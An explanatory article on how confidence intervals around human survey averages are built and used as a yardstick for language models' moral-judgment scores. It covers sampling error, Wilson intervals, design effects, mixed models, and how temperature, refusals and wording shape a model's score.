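# Human survey confidence intervals as a yardstick for language models' moral judgments

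## What the human band is and how it is used

Researchers have spent several years checking how closely the moral judgments of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, match people's. They usually ask a sample of people to rate some statements or scenarios, give the models the same wording, and compare the two sets of scores. The human band is the 95 percent confidence interval around the human sample's average score (a range, explained below, that allows for chance in who took the survey). Researchers draw it on a plot as the reference for the models' scores.

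One axis of the plot shows the score, say from 1 to 7, and the other lists the models, each with a point at its score. A straight line across the plot marks the human average, and a shaded strip around it shows the confidence interval. Readers usually take a point inside the strip to mean that the model judges about as people do, and a point outside to mean that it diverges from them.

The width of the human band reflects how precisely one survey estimated an average. It doesn't measure how much people disagree with each other, which is usually much larger, and mistaking one for the other causes a good deal of confusion.

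Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, have a figure of almost exactly this form. People and five models judged a physician who either kept silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. The figure has a dashed line for the human value, shading for its 95 percent interval and one marker per model. The plotted value is a regression coefficient that measures how strongly the motives raters saw in the physician were associated with their view of his character, so a human band can surround statistics other than averages. Wu and Dreher also ran a significance test for each model and filled in the markers of those that differed significantly from the human value, so readers don't have to judge the differences by eye.

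### What the scores are

A moral-judgment score is a number that records how a person or a model judged something. Several kinds of question can produce such a score, including agreement ratings. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, nine statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement is that the deaths of innocent bystanders can be morally necessary when more lives are saved. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) had models rate the same nine statements.

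A wrongness rating measures how bad a rater judges an act to be. In one prompt from *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025), a girl laughs at a classmate who forgets her lines in a school play, and the model rates the act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong).

Forced-choice questions have no rating scale. In *Moral Decision-Making During COVID-19*, participants read about a runaway trolley heading for five workmen and answered yes or no to pushing a large stranger onto the tracks to stop it. A single answer can only be scored 1 or 0, so the human score has to be the share of people who gave a particular answer. In the human survey for *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 132 people chose between actions in 20 scenarios, and the proportion who chose to break a moral rule served as the human counterpart of a model's likelihood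 of doing so.

### Why anyone wants a human reference

Most moral questions have no answer key, because informed and reasonable people continue to disagree about them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make this point in *Beyond Verdicts*, which surveys 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models. Of those papers, 52 nevertheless compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowd workers' labels or expert opinion, while only ten tested whether a verdict fell within reasonable bounds. A human average used as a reference shows only where a group of people stands on a question, so a researcher can measure a model's distance from it without claiming that the group is right.

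The human average alone is not enough to interpret a model's score. Suppose people average 4.0 on some item and a model scores 4.3. The gap may not be meaningful, because a second sample of people might also have averaged 4.3. Sampling error is the difference between a sample's average and the whole population's average that arises only from who ended up in the sample.

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much average moral ratings varied within its own human data. The study had 727 Americans rate moral scenarios on a scale from −4 to +4, split the data in half at random, and compared the halves' average ratings for each scenario. Over 1,000 such splits, the halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in every split. A difference of this size is not a reason to conclude that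 one half of the sample was out of line with human morality, and a model that misses the human average by a similar amount should be given the same allowance. An interval around the human average shows roughly how large that allowance should be.

### A survey of 25 people

In an invented example, 25 people chosen at random from a population rate the statement "It is acceptable to lie to a friend to spare their feelings" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

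| Rating | People who gave it | Distance from the average | People × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | +2 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | +3 | 9 |

The ratings add up to 100, and 100 divided by 25 gives an average of 4.0.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around that average. The squared distances in the last column add up to 54. Dividing by 24 (one less than the number of people, a standard correction for estimating the average from the same answers) gives 2.25, whose square root is 1.5. A typical answer is therefore about 1.5 points from the average.

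The standard error measures how far the sample's average is likely to lie from the population's average. For a simple random sample, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, here 1.5 / √25 = 0.3. It is much smaller than the standard deviation because high and low answers partly cancel in an average. It describes how much the averages would spread if the survey were repeated many times. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates this with an imagined study of blood sugar in 36 people. The standard deviation is 30 units, so the standard error is 30 / 6 = 5. In 10,000 simulated repeats of the study, the averages had a standard deviation of 5.01.

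To get the band, the researcher multiplies the standard error by a number that depends on the sample size and the chosen confidence level. For 25 people and 95 percent confidence, this multiplier is about 2.06. The band therefore extends 2.06 × 0.3 ≈ 0.62 on either side of the average, from 3.38 to 4.62.

The 95 percent is the method's long-run success rate. If many researchers each drew a fresh random sample of 25 and computed a band this way, about 95 percent of their bands would contain the population's average. The band from 3.38 to 4.62 either contains that average or does not, and we cannot tell which from the 25 answers. Even experienced people seem to find this idea difficult. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how researchers, students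 and professionals understand such statistics. It found misreadings in every group. People commonly took a confidence interval as a range with a given probability of containing the true value, or as a forecast of future results.

A simpler mistake, which matters more for the plot, is to read the human band as the range that contains most people's answers. Only five of the 25 people in the survey, those who answered 4, are inside the band. The range that should contain most people's answers (the individual range) is calculated from the standard deviation. Two standard deviations on either side of 4.0 cover 1 to 7, the entire scale.

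The same survey can therefore yield very different bands. One standard error on each side covers 3.7 to 4.3, the 95 percent band covers 3.38 to 4.62, and two standard deviations cover everything. Published figures also vary. Marraffini and colleagues plot standard errors, while Kirgis plots 95 percent intervals on the difference between models and people, so human judgment sits at zero. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) shows the general public as a dotted line at zero, and its plots have 95 percent error bars. The caption is the first thing to check, since even specialists confuse these quantities. The tutorial *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* lists confusing standard deviation with standard error among the most common data-entry mistakes in that field.

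A sample of 25 people is realistic. One of the human studies in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had 25 participants, who made 250 choices in total. The comparison group in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) was four graduate students in computer science. None of the eleven models differed significantly from those four on a five-point scale, but this is weak evidence that the models match people in general, because four people are too few to estimate a human average precisely. When the models answered in open-ended text, nine of the eleven did differ significantly.

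### Three questions in one strip

People who look at a human band tend to have one of three questions, and the plot makes these easy to confuse.

The human band was built to test whether a model is near the population average, but it does so only for the score being measured. In Wu and Dreher's study, people who read that the physician had reported the fraud rated his character 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale than people who read that he had kept silent (95 percent interval 0.86 to 1.60). DeepSeek-V3's rating rose by 1.12, which is inside the interval. The same responses also included ratings of how far the physician wanted to help others. The human ratings on this score barely changed (−0.01, interval −0.50 to 0.48), while DeepSeek-V3's rose by 1.74, far outside the interval.

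Nearness is also different from correlation, which researchers often report instead. Two sets of scores correlate when they rise and fall together across scenarios, however far apart they are. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that a team led by Matthew Grizzard compared two older OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations.

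**Would the model pass for one person?** The right yardstick for this question is the range of individual answers. In the survey about lying to a friend, a model that always answers 6 is far outside the band, but three of the 25 respondents also answered 6. Any whole number from 1 to 7 would pass, so passing means very little on a question that divides people this much. Researchers interested in this question usually use human judges instead of comparing ratings. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 299 American adults rate the quality of moral evaluations without knowing their source, and asked them to tell the human ones from those written by GPT-4. A similar study of GPT-3.5 variants, *A moral Turing test*, also looked for features of the text, such as formal reasoning cues, that affected how well people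 identified the author. Both designs depend on written judgments, because a single number on a rating scale doesn't show whether a person or a model gave it.

**Does the model reproduce the spread of human answers?** Imagine asking a model about the lie 100 times. If it answers 4 every time, its average is 4.0, in the dead centre of the band, and its standard deviation is zero where the human one is 1.5. If it answers 1 half the time and 7 the other half, its average is again 4.0, and its standard deviation is about 3. The two models share a single point on the plot. (A lone yes-or-no question is an exception, because the share of yes answers fixes the spread as well.)

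In practice, models' answers tend to vary less than people's. In Wu and Dreher's study, each model gave the top rating to all three items about the physician's sense of duty in between 45 and 71 percent of its responses. Dillion and colleagues put each of their scenarios to four models 500 times, with random variation switched on, and compared the resulting spread with the human one. This was consistently among the weakest of the five methods they tried for estimating the human spread. The models generally came closer when the prompt asked them to estimate the standard deviation of people's answers, or the share of people who would choose each rating. So the spread of a model's repeated answers is a poor measure of how much people disagree, though the same model may estimate that disagreement fairly well when asked. The human band doesn't help distinguish these cases, because it contains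 no information about the spread of the models' answers.

### Convergence toward humans and agreement among models

When the points on such a plot bunch together, they show agreement among models, which means that the models' scores lie near one another, wherever the human average may be. This is different from convergence toward humans, in which model scores move nearer to the human average, for example from small models to large ones or from one release to the next.

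In the survey about the lie, three successive releases that score 6.0, 5.2 and 4.5 are converging toward humans, although only the last is inside the band. Five models that all score between 5.4 and 5.6 agree closely with each other, but all are well outside the band. A single plot of today's models can show that they agree, but it can show convergence toward humans only if the models are ordered by size or date. Models that are all close to the human average must also be fairly close to each other. If each is within 0.3 points of the average, no two can be more than 0.6 apart. But models that agree with each other, like the five above, can still be far from the human average.

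Models agree with each other a great deal. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of frontier models gave moral scenarios the same final label at an average rate of 0.912, compared with 0.881 for the human annotators. Most of those models also stayed close to the human majority, so in this case models that agreed with each other also mostly agreed with people, at least for the labels.

Human ratings of the whistleblowing physician's wish to help others were about the same whether or not he spoke up, but all five models gave higher ratings when he did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. All five increases lie above the human interval, and the largest is more than five times the smallest. Wu and Dreher leave the cause open, but list training data, later fine-tuning, how the models interpret the prompt and how they use rating scales as possibilities.

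## How the human interval is built

The survey about lying to a friend needed only a few lines of arithmetic because the example started with 25 people chosen at random. Real studies rarely start with a random sample. A researcher has to choose a population, recruit people from it, ask them the questions, score the answers and average the scores before calculating an interval. The usual formulas account only for chance in who took part. Mistakes in the other steps can shift the average without widening the interval.

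### From a population to a score

For *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Adrian Sauter and Mona Schirmer surveyed 132 unpaid volunteers, of whom 114 had a European cultural background and 94 were between 18 and 34 years old. Sauter and Schirmer advise caution about applying the results to other cultures, which seems right. The average labelled "human" on the plot describes people like these participants.

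The human interval also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Sauter and Schirmer told participants to follow their first intuition and let them skip any scenario they found too sensitive. Participants knew from the consent form that the researchers would compare their choices with those of AI systems. Everyone chose between two actions labelled A and B, whereas the models answered three differently worded forms of each question, with the actions in both orders. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that people asked to think for longer might have answered differently. Their participants reacted less to spelled-out consequences than to emotional detail or family ties, and weighing consequences may take the slower thinking that the instructions discouraged.

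Each of the 20 scenarios had a plain version and three others that each added one element: explicit consequences, vivid suffering, or a close relationship to the person affected. Each participant saw one version of each scenario. The human score for a version is the share of participants shown that version who chose to break the moral rule.

### Formulas for averages and shares

Written as a formula, the human band around an average rating is

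average ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation, n is the number of people and t is the multiplier. The multiplier is larger for small samples, because the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few answers and may get it badly wrong. The table uses the standard deviation of 1.5 from the survey about the lie. Its last column is for yes-or-no questions, with a formula explained below.

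| People | Multiplier t | Average rating | Share, at an even vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.18 | ±2.39 | ±35 points |
| 10 | 2.26 | ±1.07 | ±26 points |
| 25 | 2.06 | ±0.62 | ±18 points |
| 100 | 1.98 | ±0.30 | ±10 points |
| 1,000 | 1.96 | ±0.09 | ±3 points |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many people. With four people, the size of the graduate-student comparison group in the human-rights study, the interval would be almost five points wide on a seven-point scale.

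For a share p out of n answers, the textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works well for large samples with fairly even votes, but badly when nearly everyone agrees. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Weijia Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of individuals, each described by two past acts, and asked which individual was morally better. On one pair, 23 of the 25 chose the individual whom the models preferred. The textbook formula gives an interval from 81 to 103 percent, even though a share cannot exceed 100 percent. If all 25 had agreed, the interval would have had zero width, wrongly implying that there was no uncertainty about how other people would answer.

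Zhang and colleagues used the Wilson interval instead. The textbook formula relies on the standard error that would apply if the observed share were exactly the true one. Wilson's method considers every possible true share, works out the standard error that belongs to it, and keeps those shares that would make the observed result unsurprising. With z = 1.96, the interval is

centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

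half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))

This gives an interval of 75.0 to 97.8 percent for 23 out of 25, and would give 87 to 100 percent for 25 out of 25. The interval extends further from the observed share towards the middle of the scale than towards the end, because there is more room for error on that side.

### How many people stand behind one point

Each human share in the survey is based on answers from only some of the 132 participants. If every participant gave all 20 answers, the survey collected 132 × 20 = 2,640 answers across 80 versions of the scenarios, or 33 per version if they were spread evenly. When those 33 answers are divided about 50–50, the confidence interval for a single version is about ±17 percentage points by the textbook formula, or ±16 by Wilson's.

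The actual number of answers per version could differ from 33. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* gives the total number of participants in its description of the survey, but not the number of answers for each version, which would fall whenever a participant skipped a scenario. If software assigned the versions independently at random, most would get between 23 and 43 answers by chance, so their intervals would range from ±20 to ±15 points.

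The uncertainty is even larger for a difference between two versions, about ±24 points with 33 people in each group and votes near even. The effects Sauter and Schirmer were looking for are much smaller. On average, the share of people who chose to break the rule rose by 8.3 points when the scenario added consequences (reported 95 percent interval 4 to 13), 10.5 with emotional detail (4 to 18) and 12.2 with a close relationship (5 to 19). None of these intervals includes zero, because an average over 20 scenarios can reliably show a shift too small to detect in a single one.

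So the survey is good evidence that context moves people's choices but weak evidence about any particular dilemma, which matters because some of the analysis goes dilemma by dilemma. Sauter and Schirmer class a scenario as ambiguous if between 40 and 60 percent of people would break the rule. If the population were split exactly evenly on a scenario, a sample of 33 would still put it outside that range about 30 percent of the time. They also interpret the scenarios where people shifted by more than 20 points and those where people shifted by less than 5, but with ±24 points of noise, a scenario could easily end up in the wrong group. For the version that added consequences, the reported effect size implies that shifts varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 11 points, when chance alone would produce 11 or 12.

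### Several answers from one person

All the formulas above assume independent answers, and surveys often violate this assumption by asking each person several questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 25 participants each judged ten preselected pairs, mixed into a questionnaire of 40. Five of those pairs compared someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to someone with two minor virtues. On these five, participants agreed with the models in 78 of 125 answers, or 62.4 percent.

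If 125 different people had given those answers, the Wilson interval would run from about 54 to 70 percent, and we could fairly conclude that most people side with the models. But a participant who forgives a hero's small failing in one pair is likely to do so in the next, so five answers from one person provide less information about the population than one answer from each of five people.

Bootstrapping by participant deals with this. The researcher draws 25 participants at random from the actual 25, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people come up two or three times, and about nine don't come up at all. Each time a person is drawn, the sample includes all of that person's answers. The researcher computes the share of agreement in this sample, then repeats the process, 100,000 times in this study. The interval is usually the middle 95 percent of the results.

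Zhang and colleagues obtained an interval of 48.8 to 76.0 percent. Because it includes 50, they conclude that agreement on these pairs does not differ reliably from an even split. Counting answers instead of people would lead to the opposite conclusion from the same 78 out of 125, but counting people is correct.

Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate (its squared standard error) divided by the variance it would have if all the answers were independent. The interval here is about 1.6 times as wide as the independent one, which makes the design effect about 2.6. The 125 answers are worth roughly 48 independent ones. When each person gives m answers, a common approximation is

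design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how strongly answers from the same person resemble each other, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for identical answers. With five answers each, a design effect of 2.6 implies a ρ of about 0.4. If ρ were 1, the 125 answers would be worth exactly 25.

When all the questions belong to one scale, such as the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, it is easier to average each person's ratings into a single score and apply the t formula to those scores. Then n is the number of people, as it should be.

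### Weighted answers

Weights can cause a similar loss. If a sample has too few older people, the researcher can count each older person's answer more heavily. This corrects the average, provided that the older people who took part resemble those who didn't. It also makes the average depend heavily on a few individuals, and the interval should widen accordingly. A standard approximation for the design effect is

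design effect = n × (sum of squared weights) / (sum of weights)²

An interval built from weighted averages is too narrow if its formula uses the actual number of participants as n. Sauter and Schirmer used unweighted shares, but their sample can illustrate the problem. It had 94 people aged 18 to 34, 21 aged 35 to 54, and 17 aged 55 or over. If the sample were weighted to represent a population divided equally among those three age groups, each of the youngest participants would get a weight of 0.47, each of the middle group 2.10, and each of the oldest 2.59. The design effect would then be 1.72, so the 132 people would give about as much precision as 77 unweighted ones, and the interval should be 31 percent wider than the one calculated with n = 132.

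### The questions are a sample too

Readers usually want a survey's 20 dilemmas to tell them about moral judgment in general, or at least about dilemmas of some general kind. A different 20 would have produced a different human average, even with the same participants. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about language experiments, in which researchers tested a handful of words and drew conclusions about words in general. He argued that the statistics should treat the words as a sample, just as they treat the people. Tal Yarkoni has since made the same argument about psychology as a whole.

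A mixed-effects model is one way to follow this advice. It allows each person and each question to have a general tendency towards one answer, and estimates how much these tendencies vary. Sauter and Schirmer fitted such a model to their survey, using log-odds, a scale that stretches shares near 0 and 100 percent. The tendency to break the rule had a standard deviation of 0.55 between people and 1.25 between scenarios, so answers depended a good deal more on the scenario than on the person.

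The mixed model gives a much wider interval than treating the answers as independent. Across the plain versions of the 20 scenarios, people chose to break the rule 57 percent of the time on average. If the roughly 660 answers were treated as independent, the 95 percent interval would be about ±4 points, or 8 points wide. The mixed model estimates 61 percent for a typical person facing a typical scenario (the figures differ because the model averages log-odds, not shares). From its published standard error of 0.299, the 95 percent interval works out to 46 to 74 percent, about 28 points wide.

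The extra width comes mostly from the scenarios, which contribute 1.25²/20 ≈ 0.078 to the total squared standard error of 0.299² ≈ 0.089, or almost nine tenths. The participants contribute 0.55²/132 ≈ 0.002. Adding a thousand participants would therefore barely narrow the interval, while adding 20 scenarios would narrow it substantially.

Whether a human interval should include uncertainty from the choice of dilemmas depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a model matches people on these 20 dilemmas, there is no need to treat them as a sample. The wider interval may also overstate the uncertainty in a comparison, because the model and the people answer the same dilemmas. A dilemma that pushes everyone towards breaking the rule raises both scores, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference. The gap between model and people still varies from one dilemma to the next. A claim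 about moral judgment in general has to allow for that variation, which an interval around the human average doesn't include.

Zhang and colleagues treated their ten pairs as fixed, which suits their conclusion about those pairs. They state that their intervals for the models' scores have a similar limit, since these intervals reflect noise in the models' choices but not how the scores might have differed with other acts.

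A mixed model also can't make a selective set of questions representative. Sauter and Schirmer drew their 20 scenarios from a collection of deliberately ambiguous dilemmas and covered four of the collection's ten moral rules, including "do not kill" and "do your duty". The interval from 46 to 74 percent applies at best to other dilemmas like those, not to everyday questions such as whether to lie to a friend.

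### The wrong population

A larger sample narrows the interval, but the interval still estimates the average of the population the researcher recruited from. Suppose adults in general would average 4.0 on the question about lying to a friend, but people under 35 would average 4.5, and the researcher recruits only people under 35. With 25 participants, the interval includes 4.0 nearly two times out of three. With 2,500, it extends only 0.06 points on each side of a value near 4.5 and practically never includes 4.0. The larger study is therefore more likely to mislead anyone who takes its interval as an estimate for adults in general.

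Differences between countries make this a practical problem. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports on "Moral stereotyping in large language models", a paper by Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The researchers had survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated statements about six areas of morality, such as care, loyalty and purity, on a scale from 1 to 5. They asked several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each country would answer.

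The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The gaps were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. These are older models, and their task was to predict other people's answers, not to give their own moral judgments. But the human data are relevant to any human interval, because each country has its own average, and a model's distance from one is a poor guide to its distance from another.

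If all 90,802 people were pooled into one interval and individual answers had a standard deviation of 1, the interval would extend less than 0.01 points on each side of the average. Its centre would depend on how many people took part in each country, and it might describe none of the 48 countries well. Even a separate interval for each country, with about 1,900 people on average, would extend only about 0.05 points each way.

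Zewail and colleagues tried to correct the samples. According to Dolan, they adjusted the answers to match each country's age and sex distribution, using World Bank census data. They also surveyed 4,666 more people in nine countries in local languages, and found the same underestimation of non-Western values. But these steps can't fix the problem that the main survey was online. People who take online surveys may be more educated or more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours of the same age and sex. Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researcher has measured and knows the population figures for, and the width of an interval doesn't show whether the sample was unrepresentative in some other way.

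### Fresh surveys and borrowed norms

So far the human data have mostly come from people who answered the same questions as the models at about the same time, which is the main advantage of a fresh survey. Its usual weakness is a small sample, because surveying people takes money and patience.

The alternative is to use a human average from earlier research. Earlier samples are often bigger, and researchers can rebuild the interval if the original paper gives the average, standard deviation and sample size, as it might for a sample like the 282 people of Kahane and colleagues. The interval then covers chance in who took part in the original study. It doesn't cover changes in wording, translation or public opinion since then, so researchers have to argue separately that these are small.

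Sometimes a borrowed human value has no interval. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had other models sort 13 models' answers to moral dilemmas into the six stages of Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. One of their figures compares how much each model's stage varied with the human standard deviation, given as about 0.75. They conclude from this comparison that even the most variable model is considerably less sensitive to context than people are.

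The paper gives no source, sample size or interval for the 0.75, either in the caption or elsewhere. It lists typical human percentages for the six stages (about 5, 10, 15, 50, 15 and 5 percent), also without a source. A population with those percentages has a standard deviation of about 1.13, so the 0.75 doesn't come from that list. It could be a different quantity, such as how much one person's stage varies across several dilemmas, which would be the better comparison for a single model. Calculating that would require data in which the same people responded to several dilemmas, and the paper identifies none.

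Kasat and colleagues cite the Moral Machine experiment and the broader literature on moral development for two other human reference values. The experiment asked people whom to spare in life-or-death dilemmas and did not measure Kohlberg stages.

Readers can't tell whether the 0.75 line is based on 30 people or 3,000, or whether a reasonable interval around it would overlap some of the models' values. A line without an interval also looks more exact than a band, even though less evidence supports it here. The 0.75 figure may still be right, since people may well vary more than these models do.

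### What a study should report

Poor documentation of human data is common across AI evaluation. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines, which are human results used as a reference for models. They used a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, based on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly.

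*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns some of these concerns into a reporting standard. It covers how AI companies report tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge in the documents they publish with new models. It doesn't cover moral surveys, but most of its criteria for human baselines also apply to them.

At a minimum, a report has to give the number of human participants, their qualifications and a summary of their results. For full credit, it also has to describe how the researchers recruited them, disclose anything about recruitment that could have biased the sample, give a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval, and explain any differences between the human test and the models' test. A further item covers how the researchers elicited the human answers. The standard's invented example reports 15 experts, 13 of them based in the United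 States, with an average score of 62 percent and an interval from 51.7 to 72.3. A report without a human baseline should explain why it has none and offer another point of comparison.

Oddly, the standard's minimum includes an uncertainty measure for the models' scores, but the human scores need one only for full credit. Yet McCaslin and colleagues themselves argue that without uncertainty measures on both sides, readers can't know whether an apparent difference or similarity is due to chance. They also cite Wei and colleagues' advice that researchers calculate the sample size they need before they start. A small human sample may well be the larger source of error, so there is a good case for making the human interval part of the minimum too.

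For a moral survey, "qualifications" would mean who the participants are, since there is no obvious group of experts whose verdict everyone accepts. Sauter and Schirmer's survey does fairly well by this standard. They report the number of participants (132), their ages and cultural backgrounds, the instructions, and intervals for the average shifts, but not how they recruited the participants or how many answers each version received.

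Companies don't follow the standard consistently even in the field it was written for. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the criteria and found noticeable differences. The standard also requires the report itself to include the details about the human participants, even if someone else collected the data or described the participants elsewhere. This requirement would be especially useful for borrowed norms, because anyone who drew a human line at 0.75 would have to state beside it how many people it came from and how uncertain it is.

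## How a model's score is placed beside the human one

A model's score needs as much explanation as the human one because it often changes with the researchers' choices. They decide how to word the question, what form the answer may take, how much randomness to allow, how many times to ask, and how to handle refusals.

### From prompt to point

In one dilemma from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, a criminal gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Sauter and Schirmer used three question forms, which asked their 22 models to choose A or B, compare the two actions, or repeat the preferred action. They presented the actions in both orders and made ten calls for each version, which gives 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 answers per model and dilemma. Every call started a fresh session, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

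The answers can vary because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Values below 1 favour the likeliest tokens, and 0 always selects the likeliest one. Sauter and Schirmer used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

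Researchers then convert the model's text answers into data. Sauter and Schirmer's software first used fixed rules to look for a recognisable choice, and a language model then sorted out the refusals and unclear answers. The way researchers treat refusals can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model breaks the moral rule in 24 of 60 answers, keeps it in 16 and refuses to choose in 20. Its score is 60 percent if the researchers drop the refusals, but 40 percent if they count a refusal as not breaking the rule.

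Refusals are common enough to matter. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave an older model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, 50,000 dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes. About 20 percent of its answers contained no clear choice. Oh and Demberg dropped these answers, although they thought refusing to choose was a good response in principle. In a later experiment, they tried to prevent refusals by telling the model never to start its response with "I". The instruction changed 87 percent of its valid choices.

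The answer format has large effects too. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a personal conflict. When four models picked a verdict from a fixed list, they blamed the narrator alone in 38.2 percent of cases. When they received only the post, without instructions, this fell to 9.2 percent, and 21 percent of the replies gave no verdict. Another model sorted the free-text replies into categories. This sorting is uncertain, since two human annotators agreed on only 66 percent of a sample, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. It may be fair to compare a model's questionnaire score with the scores of people who filled in the same questionnaire, but that score is a poor guide to what the model tells someone who asks for advice.

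### Three numbers from one model

In a hypothetical example, researchers ask a model to rate the statement "It is acceptable to break a promise to a friend in order to help a stranger" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They run the prompt ten times at temperature 1 and can also see the model's token probabilities.

| Rating | Model's probability | Answers in ten calls |
|---|---|---|
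| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4 |

The most frequent answer is 5. The average of the ten answers is 4.0. The average weighted by token probabilities is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.40 = 3.85.

Suppose that 100 people rated the same statement, with an average of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The human confidence interval runs from 3.46 to 3.94. The model's weighted average is inside it, the average of its ten answers is just outside, and its most frequent answer is more than a point above it.

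The averages of 4.0 and 3.85 differ only by chance, and more calls at temperature 1 would bring them together. But at temperature 0.5, the average of many calls would approach 4.34, and at 0 it would be 5. Researchers who lower the temperature to get tidier answers therefore also move the score towards the most frequent answer.

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) put each item of a 30-question moral questionnaire to a model 50 times, kept the most frequent answer, and compared the resulting scores with human averages. The most frequent answer can differ from the average. In the survey about lying to a friend, 3 and 5 tied as the most frequent human answers, while the average was 4. Because the human band surrounds an average, an average is also the better choice for the model.

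Weighting ratings by their token probabilities removes run-to-run noise with a single call, but researchers often can't see the probabilities of commercial models. The method also doesn't work well if the model writes out its reasoning before the rating, since the probabilities then depend on that particular reasoning. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) used repeated calls for its estimates and added the probability method where the probabilities were available.

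Averaging doesn't help much if a model nearly always gives the same answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Takemoto of the driverless-car dilemmas, in which larger models agreed closely with people's overall preferences but applied them almost deterministically, while people's preferences were graded. If 70 percent of people would spare the younger person and a model does so every time, the model agrees with the majority but its score is 30 points above the human one.

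### What a model's error bar measures

An error bar calculated from repeated calls shows how much the average would vary if researchers sent the same prompt again, the same number of times. In the example, the model's answers have a standard deviation of about 1.2. The 95 percent bar is therefore about ±0.85 with ten calls, ±0.14 with 300 and ±0.02 with 10,000. At temperature 0 it has almost no width from the start. (Not quite none, because commercial services sometimes return different answers even at 0.)

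A confidence interval from 300 calls to one model measures something different from one based on 300 people, even though the formula is the same. The 300 people are separate members of a population, so we can use their answers to learn about people who weren't asked. The 300 calls are draws from a single probability distribution, which belongs to one model and one prompt. The nearest human equivalent would be to ask one person the same question 300 times, wiping their memory after each answer. We would learn very precisely how that person responds to that wording, but we wouldn't learn how their neighbours would respond or how other wordings would change the answers.

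If researchers use k wordings and make m calls with each, the uncertainty about the model's average on one item is

squared standard error = w²/k + r²/(k × m)

where w is the standard deviation between wordings and r is the standard deviation between calls with the same wording. More calls reduce only the second term. Take r = 1.2 and suppose that w = 0.4. With 300 calls on one wording, the standard error is about 0.41, but a bar based on repeated calls would imply 0.07. Spreading the same 300 calls over ten wordings would bring the true figure down to 0.14. The choice of items adds a further term, which shrinks only with more items, as it did for the human average.

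A short bar can therefore be very misleading. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96 percent of the posts, but 39 percent of its verdicts changed when the same instructions moved from the user's message to the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The length of the bar also depends heavily on the model. The stability of repeated answers differed more than tenfold across the 15 models in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*.

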